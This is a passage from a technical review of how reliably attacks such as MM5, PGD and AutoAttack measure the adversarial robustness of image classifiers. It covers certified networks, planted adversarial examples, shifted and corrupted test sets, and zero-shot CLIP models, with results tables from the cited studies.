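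One entry on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard provides a convenient check for robust accuracy at a fixed epsilon. It is a five-layer network with 44.73% accuracy on unaltered images. Its robust accuracy is provably at least 32.24%, and AutoAttack measured 32.64%, so AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at most 40 of the 10,000 images.

A new attack run on this network should also land between those two figures, or very slightly above. If it gives 34%, it has missed errors on at least 136 images, the difference between 34% and AutoAttack's 32.64%. A valid attack can't reach 31% if the proof is correct, so that result would point to a fault such as images that exceed the perturbation limit. Ordinary comparisons with AutoAttack can't reveal such a fault, because the lower figure would look like the result of a stronger attack.

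Verifiers can have bugs too. Talluri cites a benchmark called SoundnessBench that revealed them in three established verifiers. If an attack produces an adversarial example for an image that a verifier has certified, the researchers should first check the size of the perturbation and then suspect the verifier.

The main limitation is that easily verified networks may also be easy to attack, so a good result on one does not show that the attack will work on a large WideResNet or a model with masked gradients.

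#### Planting an adversarial example

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that works on large networks. The test slightly modifies the defended model so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example, then checks whether the attack finds one.

They keep most of the network and replace its last layer with a new two-class layer. For each image, they choose an altered version within the perturbation limit, then train the new layer to put it in one class and the original image, along with many other nearby versions, in the other. The altered version is now an adversarial example, so an attack that starts from the original image and finds no error has missed one that is known to exist.

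For 11 of 13 published defences, the attack from the original evaluation failed the test, while stronger attacks that had broken the defences passed it. Most of the developers could therefore have used the test to find out before publication that their attacks were too weak, without a reference attack or any knowledge of the model's true robust accuracy.

The test is a good way to check whether a new attack's search can use the gradients that a particular defence provides, but it is less informative about other parts of the method. With two classes there is only one possible target, so the test cannot show whether MM5 misses errors by trying only five targets. DLR cannot run unchanged because its formula needs at least three classes. The new last layer may be easier to attack than the old one, so passing the test does not prove that the attack found every error in the original model.

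### Are the reference attack's examples too easy to detect?

Another objection to AutoAttack is that it may not represent real attacks. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Strassel and colleagues (2021) argue that changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 are unrealistically strong. They found that simple detection methods could identify AutoAttack's images almost perfectly, while some other attacks fooled models about as often and were much harder to detect. Detection became even easier at higher image resolutions. On this view, robust accuracy under AutoAttack is a poor measure of a model's safety in practice, since a real system could reject the altered images.

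The objection is a good reason not to use a leaderboard figure as a measure of real-world security, but it does not show that AutoAttack measures robust accuracy badly. Robust accuracy depends on whether any permitted change fools the classifier, even if that change is easy to detect. The finding that other attacks succeed about as often with less detectable images also suggests that rejecting AutoAttack's images would not make the system safe.

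When a defence combines a classifier with a detector, a fair test must attack both together. Pintor and colleagues re-evaluated seven defences, two of which could reject suspicious inputs. With the attack set up properly, the robust accuracies of those two fell from the reported 77% and 75% to 1% and 3%.

Researchers who claim that a new attack is harder to detect should test that claim separately, with detectors that can adapt to the attack. A lower detection rate does not make up for a positive gap to AutoAttack.

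## Does an attack that is reliable on clean data stay reliable on shifted data?

The agreement plot compares MM5 with AutoAttack on original test images, but Li and colleagues use MM5 to attack each model on 80 test sets, 79 of which contain shifted images. If MM5 missed more errors on shifted images, the comparison on original images would not show it.

Running AutoAttack on every model and test set would have avoided the problem, but it takes too long. Croce and colleagues needed 11.8 hours on one GPU to attack a WideResNet-28-10 on the CIFAR-10 test set. At that speed, 80 test sets would take up to 39 days for one model, and the benchmark covers 706 models.

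### The shifted test sets

Four of the 79 shifted sets are natural shifts, which contain images from a different collection. The other 75 are corruptions. They apply 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to the original test images at five levels of severity. The natural shifts depend on the training data:

| Training data | Natural shift | Contents | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
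| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | New images from CIFAR-10's source | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | More new images from that source | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC | ImageNet images shrunk to CIFAR-10's size | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-R | Shrunken artistic renditions | 8 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | New images collected to match ImageNet | 1,000 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Images that several ResNet-50 networks got wrong | 200 |
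| ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Artistic renditions | 200 |
| ImageNet | ObjectNet | Objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | 104 |

Li and colleagues average the four natural shifts, average the 75 corruption sets, and then take the mean of the two averages:

$$R_{\text{shift}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(R_{\text{natural}} + R_{\text{corruption}}\right).$$

Each natural shift therefore makes up 12.5% of the final figure, each kind of corruption 3.3%, and each corruption at a single severity 0.67%.

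### How a shift could change an attack's reliability

A shift may change a model's confidence. Higher confidence would hinder an attack that uses cross-entropy, and lower confidence should help it. Croce and colleagues found that most l-infinity models on RobustBench are underconfident on their original test data, meaning they are right more often than their probabilities imply. The only overconfident defended model they found was the one by Ding and colleagues, which is also one of the two that stood out in the MM5 comparison. This may be a coincidence, because high confidence does not weaken the gradient of MM5's loss.

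MM5 may also choose worse targets on shifted data. It tries only the five wrong classes that the model rates most likely before the attack. In a clear photograph of a cat, a few wrong classes may be much more likely than the rest, but in a badly blurred one, dozens may be about equally likely, and the easiest target could be ranked sixth or twentieth. The risk is greatest on ImageNet, where each image has 999 wrong classes.

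Some shifted sets contain only some of the original classes. If researchers score ImageNet-R by letting the model choose among only its 200 classes, an attack that still ranks all 1,000 ImageNet classes may waste runs on targets outside those 200. It may also stop early after reaching one of those targets, although the scoring program will still mark the image as correct. To avoid this, the attack and the scoring program must use the same list of classes.

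Finally, a model usually classifies fewer shifted images correctly, which leaves fewer images for an attack to miss. If an attack misses 2% of the images on which the model can be fooled, it misses 100 out of 5,000 such images and 40 out of 2,000. On a test set of 10,000 images, its gap would fall from 1.0 points to 0.4 without any improvement in the attack.

### The test on ten models

Li and colleagues tested MM5 on shifted data with five CIFAR-10 models and five ImageNet models from RobustBench. They also ran AutoAttack, and PGD and CW with 100 steps each. They used the corruptions only at severity 3, which reduced the number of shifted sets per model from 79 to 19. They report one weighted average for all 19.

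These are the complete results for two of the ten models. The CIFAR-10 model comes from MART, a variant of adversarial training, and the ImageNet model from Engstrom and colleagues:

| Model | Images | No attack | PGD | CW | AutoAttack | MM5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART, CIFAR-10 | Original | 87.5% | 62.6% | 58.7% | 56.3% | 56.8% |
| MART, CIFAR-10 | Shifted | 70.5% | 40.3% | 37.1% | 34.7% | 35.1% |
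| Engstrom, ImageNet | Original | 62.5% | 32.9% | 32.6% | 29.2% | 29.8% |
| Engstrom, ImageNet | Shifted | 27.2% | 10.1% | 10.2% | 8.4% | 8.7% |

These two models had the largest MM5 gaps for their datasets on original images, at 0.5 and 0.6 points. On shifted images, their gaps were 0.4 and 0.3 points, and the gaps across all ten models ranged from 0.1 to 0.4 points.

PGD did much worse, and its errors varied between models. When measured with PGD on shifted images, the MART model was 2.5 points ahead of a CIFAR-10 model trained with synthetic images. Its lead was only 0.1 points with AutoAttack and 0.3 points with MM5, so PGD greatly exaggerated MART's advantage under shift.

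Averaging over the five models for each dataset gives:

| | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, shifted | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.18% | 67.62% | 61.54% | 27.52% |
| PGD | 55.28% | 34.36% | 36.62% | 12.12% |
| CW | 53.76% | 33.12% | 35.40% | 11.72% |
| AutoAttack | 51.46% | 30.98% | 32.72% | 10.22% |
| MM5 | 51.70% | 31.20% | 33.12% | 10.46% |

### Three ways to scale the gap

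On ImageNet, MM5 seems to become more reliable on shifted images if its gap is measured in points, but less reliable if the gap is measured as a share of AutoAttack's robust accuracy. The average gap falls from 0.40 points on original images to 0.24 on shifted ones. AutoAttack's robust accuracy falls faster, from 32.72% to 10.22%, so the gap rises from 1.2% to 2.3% of that accuracy.

Both comparisons mix the quality of the attack with the difficulty of the data. To separate them, the gap has to be divided by the share of images that AutoAttack breaks, which are the images that the model gets right without an attack and wrong under AutoAttack:

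$$\text{original: } \frac{0.40}{61.54 - 32.72} = 1.4\%, \qquad \text{shifted: } \frac{0.24}{27.52 - 10.22} = 1.4\%.$$

Each of the three measures answers a different question:

| Measure | Question | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, shifted | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in points | How far off is the robust accuracy? | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Gap divided by AutoAttack's robust accuracy | By what proportion is it too high? | 1.2% | 2.3% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
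| Gap divided by the images AutoAttack breaks | What share of the known errors does MM5 miss? | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The last measure is the best guide to whether an attack stays reliable. By that measure, MM5 worked about as well on shifted images as on original ones. The measure is a net miss rate, because MM5 may also break a few images that AutoAttack does not.

The same averages may explain why MM5 did not get worse. Among correctly classified images, AutoAttack broke 47% of the original ImageNet images and 63% of the shifted ones. On CIFAR-10, the share rose from 40% to 54%. Shifted images that a model still classifies correctly are apparently easier to push into a wrong class. This should help a short attack and could have offset any harm from a flatter ranking of wrong classes.

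Li and colleagues round every figure to the nearest 0.1 points, so a gap of 0.2 on one model could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. Three of the CIFAR-10 models have a gap of 0.1 on original images, and two of those three have a gap of 0.2 on shifted images, but rounding alone could explain that change. Rounding errors partly cancel in an average of five models, typically leaving an error of about 0.02 points, so the fall from 0.40 to 0.24 is too large for rounding to explain. The two miss rates of 1.4% could each be off by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, so their close match is partly luck.

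### How a weak attack changes the measured loss

A benchmark of shifted data mainly reports how much robustness the models lose. For the ten models, the choice of attack changes the answer as follows:

| | PGD | CW | AutoAttack | MM5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, loss in points | 20.9 | 20.6 | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| ImageNet, loss in points | 24.5 | 23.7 | 22.5 | 22.7 |
| CIFAR-10, share of robustness kept | 62.2% | 61.6% | 60.2% | 60.3% |
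| ImageNet, share of robustness kept | 33.1% | 33.1% | 31.2% | 31.6% |

A weak attack can exaggerate the damage from distribution shift. On ImageNet, the drop in robust accuracy from original to shifted images is two points larger under PGD than under AutoAttack, because PGD overstates robust accuracy by 3.9 points on the original images but by only 1.9 on the shifted ones.

The bias reverses when the loss is expressed as a proportion. Under PGD the ImageNet models seem to keep 33.1% of their robustness, compared with 31.2% under AutoAttack. The same weak attack can therefore make a shift look more or less harmful, depending on how the loss is calculated. MM5 has the same biases, but much smaller ones.

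### What the averages could hide

Suppose MM5 overstated robust accuracy by three points on fog and worked perfectly on every other shift. Fog is one of 15 corruptions, and the corruptions make up half the overall average, so the average would rise by 3/30, or 0.1 points, the smallest difference the published figures can show. The same failure on one natural shift would add about 0.4 points.

This averaging can make large losses on a few corruptions look small. One CIFAR-10 model, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with the HAT method and extra synthetic images, loses 43 points of robust accuracy under impulse noise, 46 under Gaussian noise and 38 under shot noise. The average losses for all CIFAR-10 l-infinity models are 12, 9 and 8 points. The model's extra losses of 30 points or more on these three corruptions lower its overall figure by only about 3.3 points.

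Testing an attack at only one severity also doesn't show whether it is reliable at others. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) warns that a model's advantage under one degree of shift may disappear when the shift is only slightly stronger. That paper is about models, but an attack's reliability may also change with severity. Compared with severity 3, an image at severity 5 has lost more detail, and the model's ranking of wrong classes may be much flatter.

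The choice of models also limits what the test can show. All ten were trained for the l-infinity norm, although 239 models in the benchmark were trained for l2. The ten exclude the two models that stood out in the agreement plot, the HAT model that collapses under noise, and all the models that Li and colleagues trained themselves. The test is good evidence that MM5 works on average for well-known l-infinity models under moderate shifts, but weak evidence that it works for any particular shift or for an unusual model.

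### When an attack fails only on new data

Recent work on vision-language models shows that an attack can be reliable on clean data but unreliable on shifted data. CLIP, the best-known of these models, matches an image to written descriptions of the possible classes, so researchers can test it on a new dataset by changing the descriptions, without further training. To make CLIP robust, they usually fine-tune its image network with adversarial training on one dataset and then measure its robustness on others.

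Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, compared six such models on TinyImageNet, the dataset used for fine-tuning, and on 15 others. The perturbation size was 1/255. The table gives results for three of the models on TinyImageNet and on STL10, a dataset with ten classes of animals and vehicles:

| Model | Dataset | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | Gap | Share of errors PGD misses |
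|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | TinyImageNet | 71.24% | 50.96% | 49.44% | +1.52 | 7% |
| TeCoA | STL10 | 85.89% | 69.78% | 69.31% | +0.47 | 3% |
| FARE | TinyImageNet | 41.86% | 3.78% | 0.12% | +3.66 | 9% |
| FARE | STL10 | 94.24% | 48.18% | 10.18% | +38.00 | 45% |
| PMG-AFT | TinyImageNet | 48.60% | 19.18% | 8.22% | +10.96 | 27% |
| PMG-AFT | STL10 | 90.41% | 72.63% | 65.45% | +7.18 | 29% |

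On FARE, PGD is less than four points weaker than AutoAttack on TinyImageNet, the training dataset, but 38 points weaker on STL10. The smaller number of correctly classified images on TinyImageNet cannot explain this difference, because the share of errors that PGD misses also rises, from 9% to 45%. FARE has almost no robustness on TinyImageNet, so even a poor attack succeeds there. It is harder to fool on STL10, where PGD's weakness becomes visible. TeCoA shows no such change, and on PMG-AFT PGD is about equally weak on both datasets.

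Part of the problem is PGD's step size, which Lu and colleagues set to 1/255, the same as epsilon. If the search starts from the original image, each colour value can only stay where it is or move to one end of its permitted range. Auto-PGD can reduce its step size as it runs.

The reference also has limits. Their AutoAttack is the "rand" version, which runs only two untargeted Auto-PGD attacks, so the full ensemble might find more errors. They did not test MM5. The classes also change from one dataset to the next, which goes beyond Li and colleagues' definition of dataset shift.

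The same experiments show that an attack's relative strength may not carry over to new kinds of model. Adaptive AutoAttack is usually somewhat stronger than AutoAttack on ordinary classifiers, but it was often weaker than even the reduced AutoAttack on CLIP models fine-tuned with a perturbation size of 2/255. Averaged over 16 datasets, the TGA-ZSR model had a robust accuracy of 12.30% under AutoAttack and 19.64% under Adaptive AutoAttack. For PMG-AFT, the figures were 2.06% and 11.83%.

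Researchers still often use the weaker attacks for this kind of test. *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025) evaluates a defence on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and a set of sketches with 10-step PGD and CW. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) uses 100-step PGD with a perturbation size of 4/255. Its method averages 8.65% on 15 datasets outside the training data, compared with 7.13% for TGA-ZSR. PGD overstated TGA-ZSR's average by 7.7 points in the 2/255 test by Lu and colleagues, so a 1.5-point lead under PGD is weak evidence of which model is more robust.

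AutoAttack is feasible when there are fewer test sets. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) gives AutoAttack results for ImageNet and 14 other datasets, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) uses it alongside PGD and CW. For a benchmark with 80 test sets per model, running AutoAttack on a sample of images would be more practical.

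### A test by shift and severity

The earlier check, which runs MM+ on a sample of the examples that MM5 failed to break, could also work on shifted data. Researchers would run AutoAttack instead of MM+ on a small sample from each shifted set and report the results for each set separately.

Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 images in one set survive MM5, and researchers run AutoAttack on 100 of them. Each success stands for 0.3 points of robust accuracy. If MM5 has overstated the model's robust accuracy by three points, AutoAttack should succeed on about ten of the 100. If MM5 has overstated it by only 0.2 points, the expected number is less than one.

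Researchers could look more closely at any set with four or more successes. This rule would catch a three-point failure about 99% of the time and a one-point failure a little less than half the time. If MM5 were off by 0.2 points everywhere, the rule would raise a false alarm on roughly one set in 200. Pooling the five severities of a corruption gives 500 images, and a one-point failure at every severity would produce about 17 successes instead of the usual three.

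For each model, checking the 80 test sets would mean running AutoAttack on 8,000 surviving images. An ordinary AutoAttack run on CIFAR-10's original test set covers about 5,000 survivors, so the check would take about as much computation as one and a half ordinary runs. The ten-model test took more computation. Robust accuracy was around 31% on the shifted sets, which left roughly 60,000 survivors for each CIFAR-10 model, yet the test gave only one average per model.

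The saving would allow a wider choice of models. The sample should include l2 models, the two models that stood out in the agreement plot, the HAT model, and several of the network designs that Li and colleagues trained. The images must be chosen at random, because a sample taken in order from files sorted by class would contain only one or two classes. Drawing different images for each set would keep one unusually hard image from affecting all 75 corruption results.

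### Could attack error explain the benchmark's findings?

Using MM5, Li and colleagues found that dataset shifts lower robust accuracy by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 l-infinity models, 20 for CIFAR-10 l2 models and 27 for ImageNet models. An MM5 error large enough to explain these drops would have shown up in the ten-model test.

They also found that robust accuracy on original images predicts robust accuracy on shifted images. For most shifts, a straight line accounts for more than 90% of the variation between models. The fit is poorer for CIFAR-10-R, ImageNet-A, noise, fog and contrast. According to OODRobustBench's website, this trend could not be assumed, because accuracy and robustness often trade off.

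Li and colleagues extend these lines to a hypothetical model with 100% robust accuracy on original images. Under dataset shift, its robust accuracy would be only 66% on CIFAR-10 with the l-infinity norm, 71% on CIFAR-10 with l2, and 43% on ImageNet. They therefore argue that existing training methods are unlikely to produce high robustness on shifted data.

The ten-model results allow a direct check of whether the attack affects this argument. The table shows the lines fitted to the five models for each dataset, once for each attack:

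| | AutoAttack | MM5 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, slope | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10, prediction at 100% | 68.4% | 68.3% | 70.6% |
| ImageNet, slope | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| ImageNet, prediction at 100% | 40.8% | 40.6% | 43.5% |

Five models are too few for reliable predictions but enough to compare the attacks. Replacing AutoAttack with MM5 barely changes the line, while replacing it with PGD raises the predicted limit by two or three points.

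Croce and colleagues used AutoAttack rather than MM5 on CIFAR-10.1, CINIC-10 and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and also found that robust accuracy on the shifted images clearly correlated with robust accuracy on the original images. According to OODRobustBench's website, that analysis covered only three shifts and 39 models, all ResNets or WideResNets. But its results agree with the larger study's, so MM5 is unlikely to have created the trend.

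Li and colleagues report that models with higher robustness on original images lose more of it under shift, but this finding depends more on how the loss is measured than on the attack. In their main table, the top CIFAR-10 model falls from 70.7% to 44.4% under dataset shift, a loss of 26.3 points, and the bottom one falls from 43.3% to 25.3%, a loss of 18.0 points. As a proportion, the top model loses less, since it keeps 63% of its robustness and the bottom one keeps 58%.

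#### Small differences between training methods

Attack error matters more when researchers compare training methods. Li and colleagues measure how far a model's robust accuracy under shift lies above or below the trend line. If MM5 overstates the original figure by e₁ and the shifted figure by e₂, this measure is off by

$$e_2 - \text{slope} \times e_1.$$

For the MART model, this is 0.4 − 0.77 × 0.5, or about zero. An attack that is slightly weak on both sets of images barely changes the result because the two errors cancel, but an attack that fails only on the shifted images adds its whole error.

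An MM5 failure of half a point on shifted images could create or remove some of the reported differences. For example, one network lies 0.30 points above the line when trained without extra data and 0.71 points above it when trained with extra real images. The result for variation regularisation, a method designed for unforeseen attacks, is safer evidence because the difference is larger. It lies 1.47 points above the line, about two points higher than an ordinary adversarially trained model.

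#### The collapse under noise

A weak attack is unlikely to explain the HAT model's collapse. Any valid attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the model's true robust accuracy on noisy images is no higher than the low figure measured. The loss could be exaggerated only if the 60.9% measured on original images were far too high. MM5 and AutoAttack roughly agree on that figure, so both would have to miss adversarial examples for tens of percent of the images.

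The collapse more likely comes from how this particular model was trained. RobustBench has three other models trained with HAT, and none of them collapses. Li and colleagues also saw sudden losses in models trained with certain kinds of data augmentation, which alters the training images to add variety.

The opposite result, where a model seems unusually robust to noise, deserves more suspicion because the noise may have made the attack fail. Running AutoAttack on a sample of the images on which the attack failed would help to rule that out.

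### Threat shift needs its own validation

Li and colleagues measure threat shift with six attacks and average the results. For CIFAR-10 models trained for the l-infinity norm, they are:

| Attack | What it may change | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| MM, l-infinity | Each colour value | 12/255 |
| MM, l2 | Colour values, with a limit on the total change | 0.5 |
| PPGD | Anything within a limit on perceptual distance | 0.5 |
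| LPA | Anything within a limit on perceptual distance | 0.5 |
| StAdv | The positions of pixels | 0.05 |
| ReColor | The image's colours | 0.06 |

Perceptual distance compares how a neural network represents two images internally, and it matches human judgement better than a norm does. These six attacks and the 80 test sets make 86 evaluations per model, or about 60,700 for all 706 models.

The comparison of MM5 with AutoAttack covers neither the larger perturbation size nor the change of norm. Both are easy to check by running AutoAttack with the same limits. AutoAttack can't serve as a reference for the other four attacks, because it searches only within norm limits. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used 40 steps for PPGD and LPA and 100 for StAdv and ReColor, settings they took from earlier work. Good results for MM5 on shifted photographs are not evidence that 100 steps are enough for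 StAdv, which moves pixels around.

One of the benchmark's most striking findings is that robust accuracy under the l-infinity norm predicts robustness to LPA and StAdv very poorly on CIFAR-10, with a straight line accounting for almost none of the variation. This may reflect real differences between the models, but an attack that works well on some models and badly on others would scatter the points in the same way.

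Three training methods that Li and colleagues consider promising lie 16.2, 10.7 and 9.4 points above the trend for threat shifts. One is Ding and colleagues' method, and another is the combination of two networks on which MM5 left robust accuracy 1.4 points higher than AutoAttack did. Xu and colleagues' model, the other model that stood out in the agreement plot, has the third-highest figure for threat shift among the 20 CIFAR-10 models in the main table. All of these models may be as robust as they appear, but a gradient attack has already had trouble with each of them, so they need to be tested with stronger attacks before anyone relies on their high figures.

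More steps and random restarts would be a simple start. PPGD and LPA can also each serve as a check on the other if they use the same network to measure perceptual distance, because both then search the same set of altered images. If either attack fools the model on an image, that image should then count as an error for both. The benchmark's average instead credits the model for errors that one of the attacks missed.
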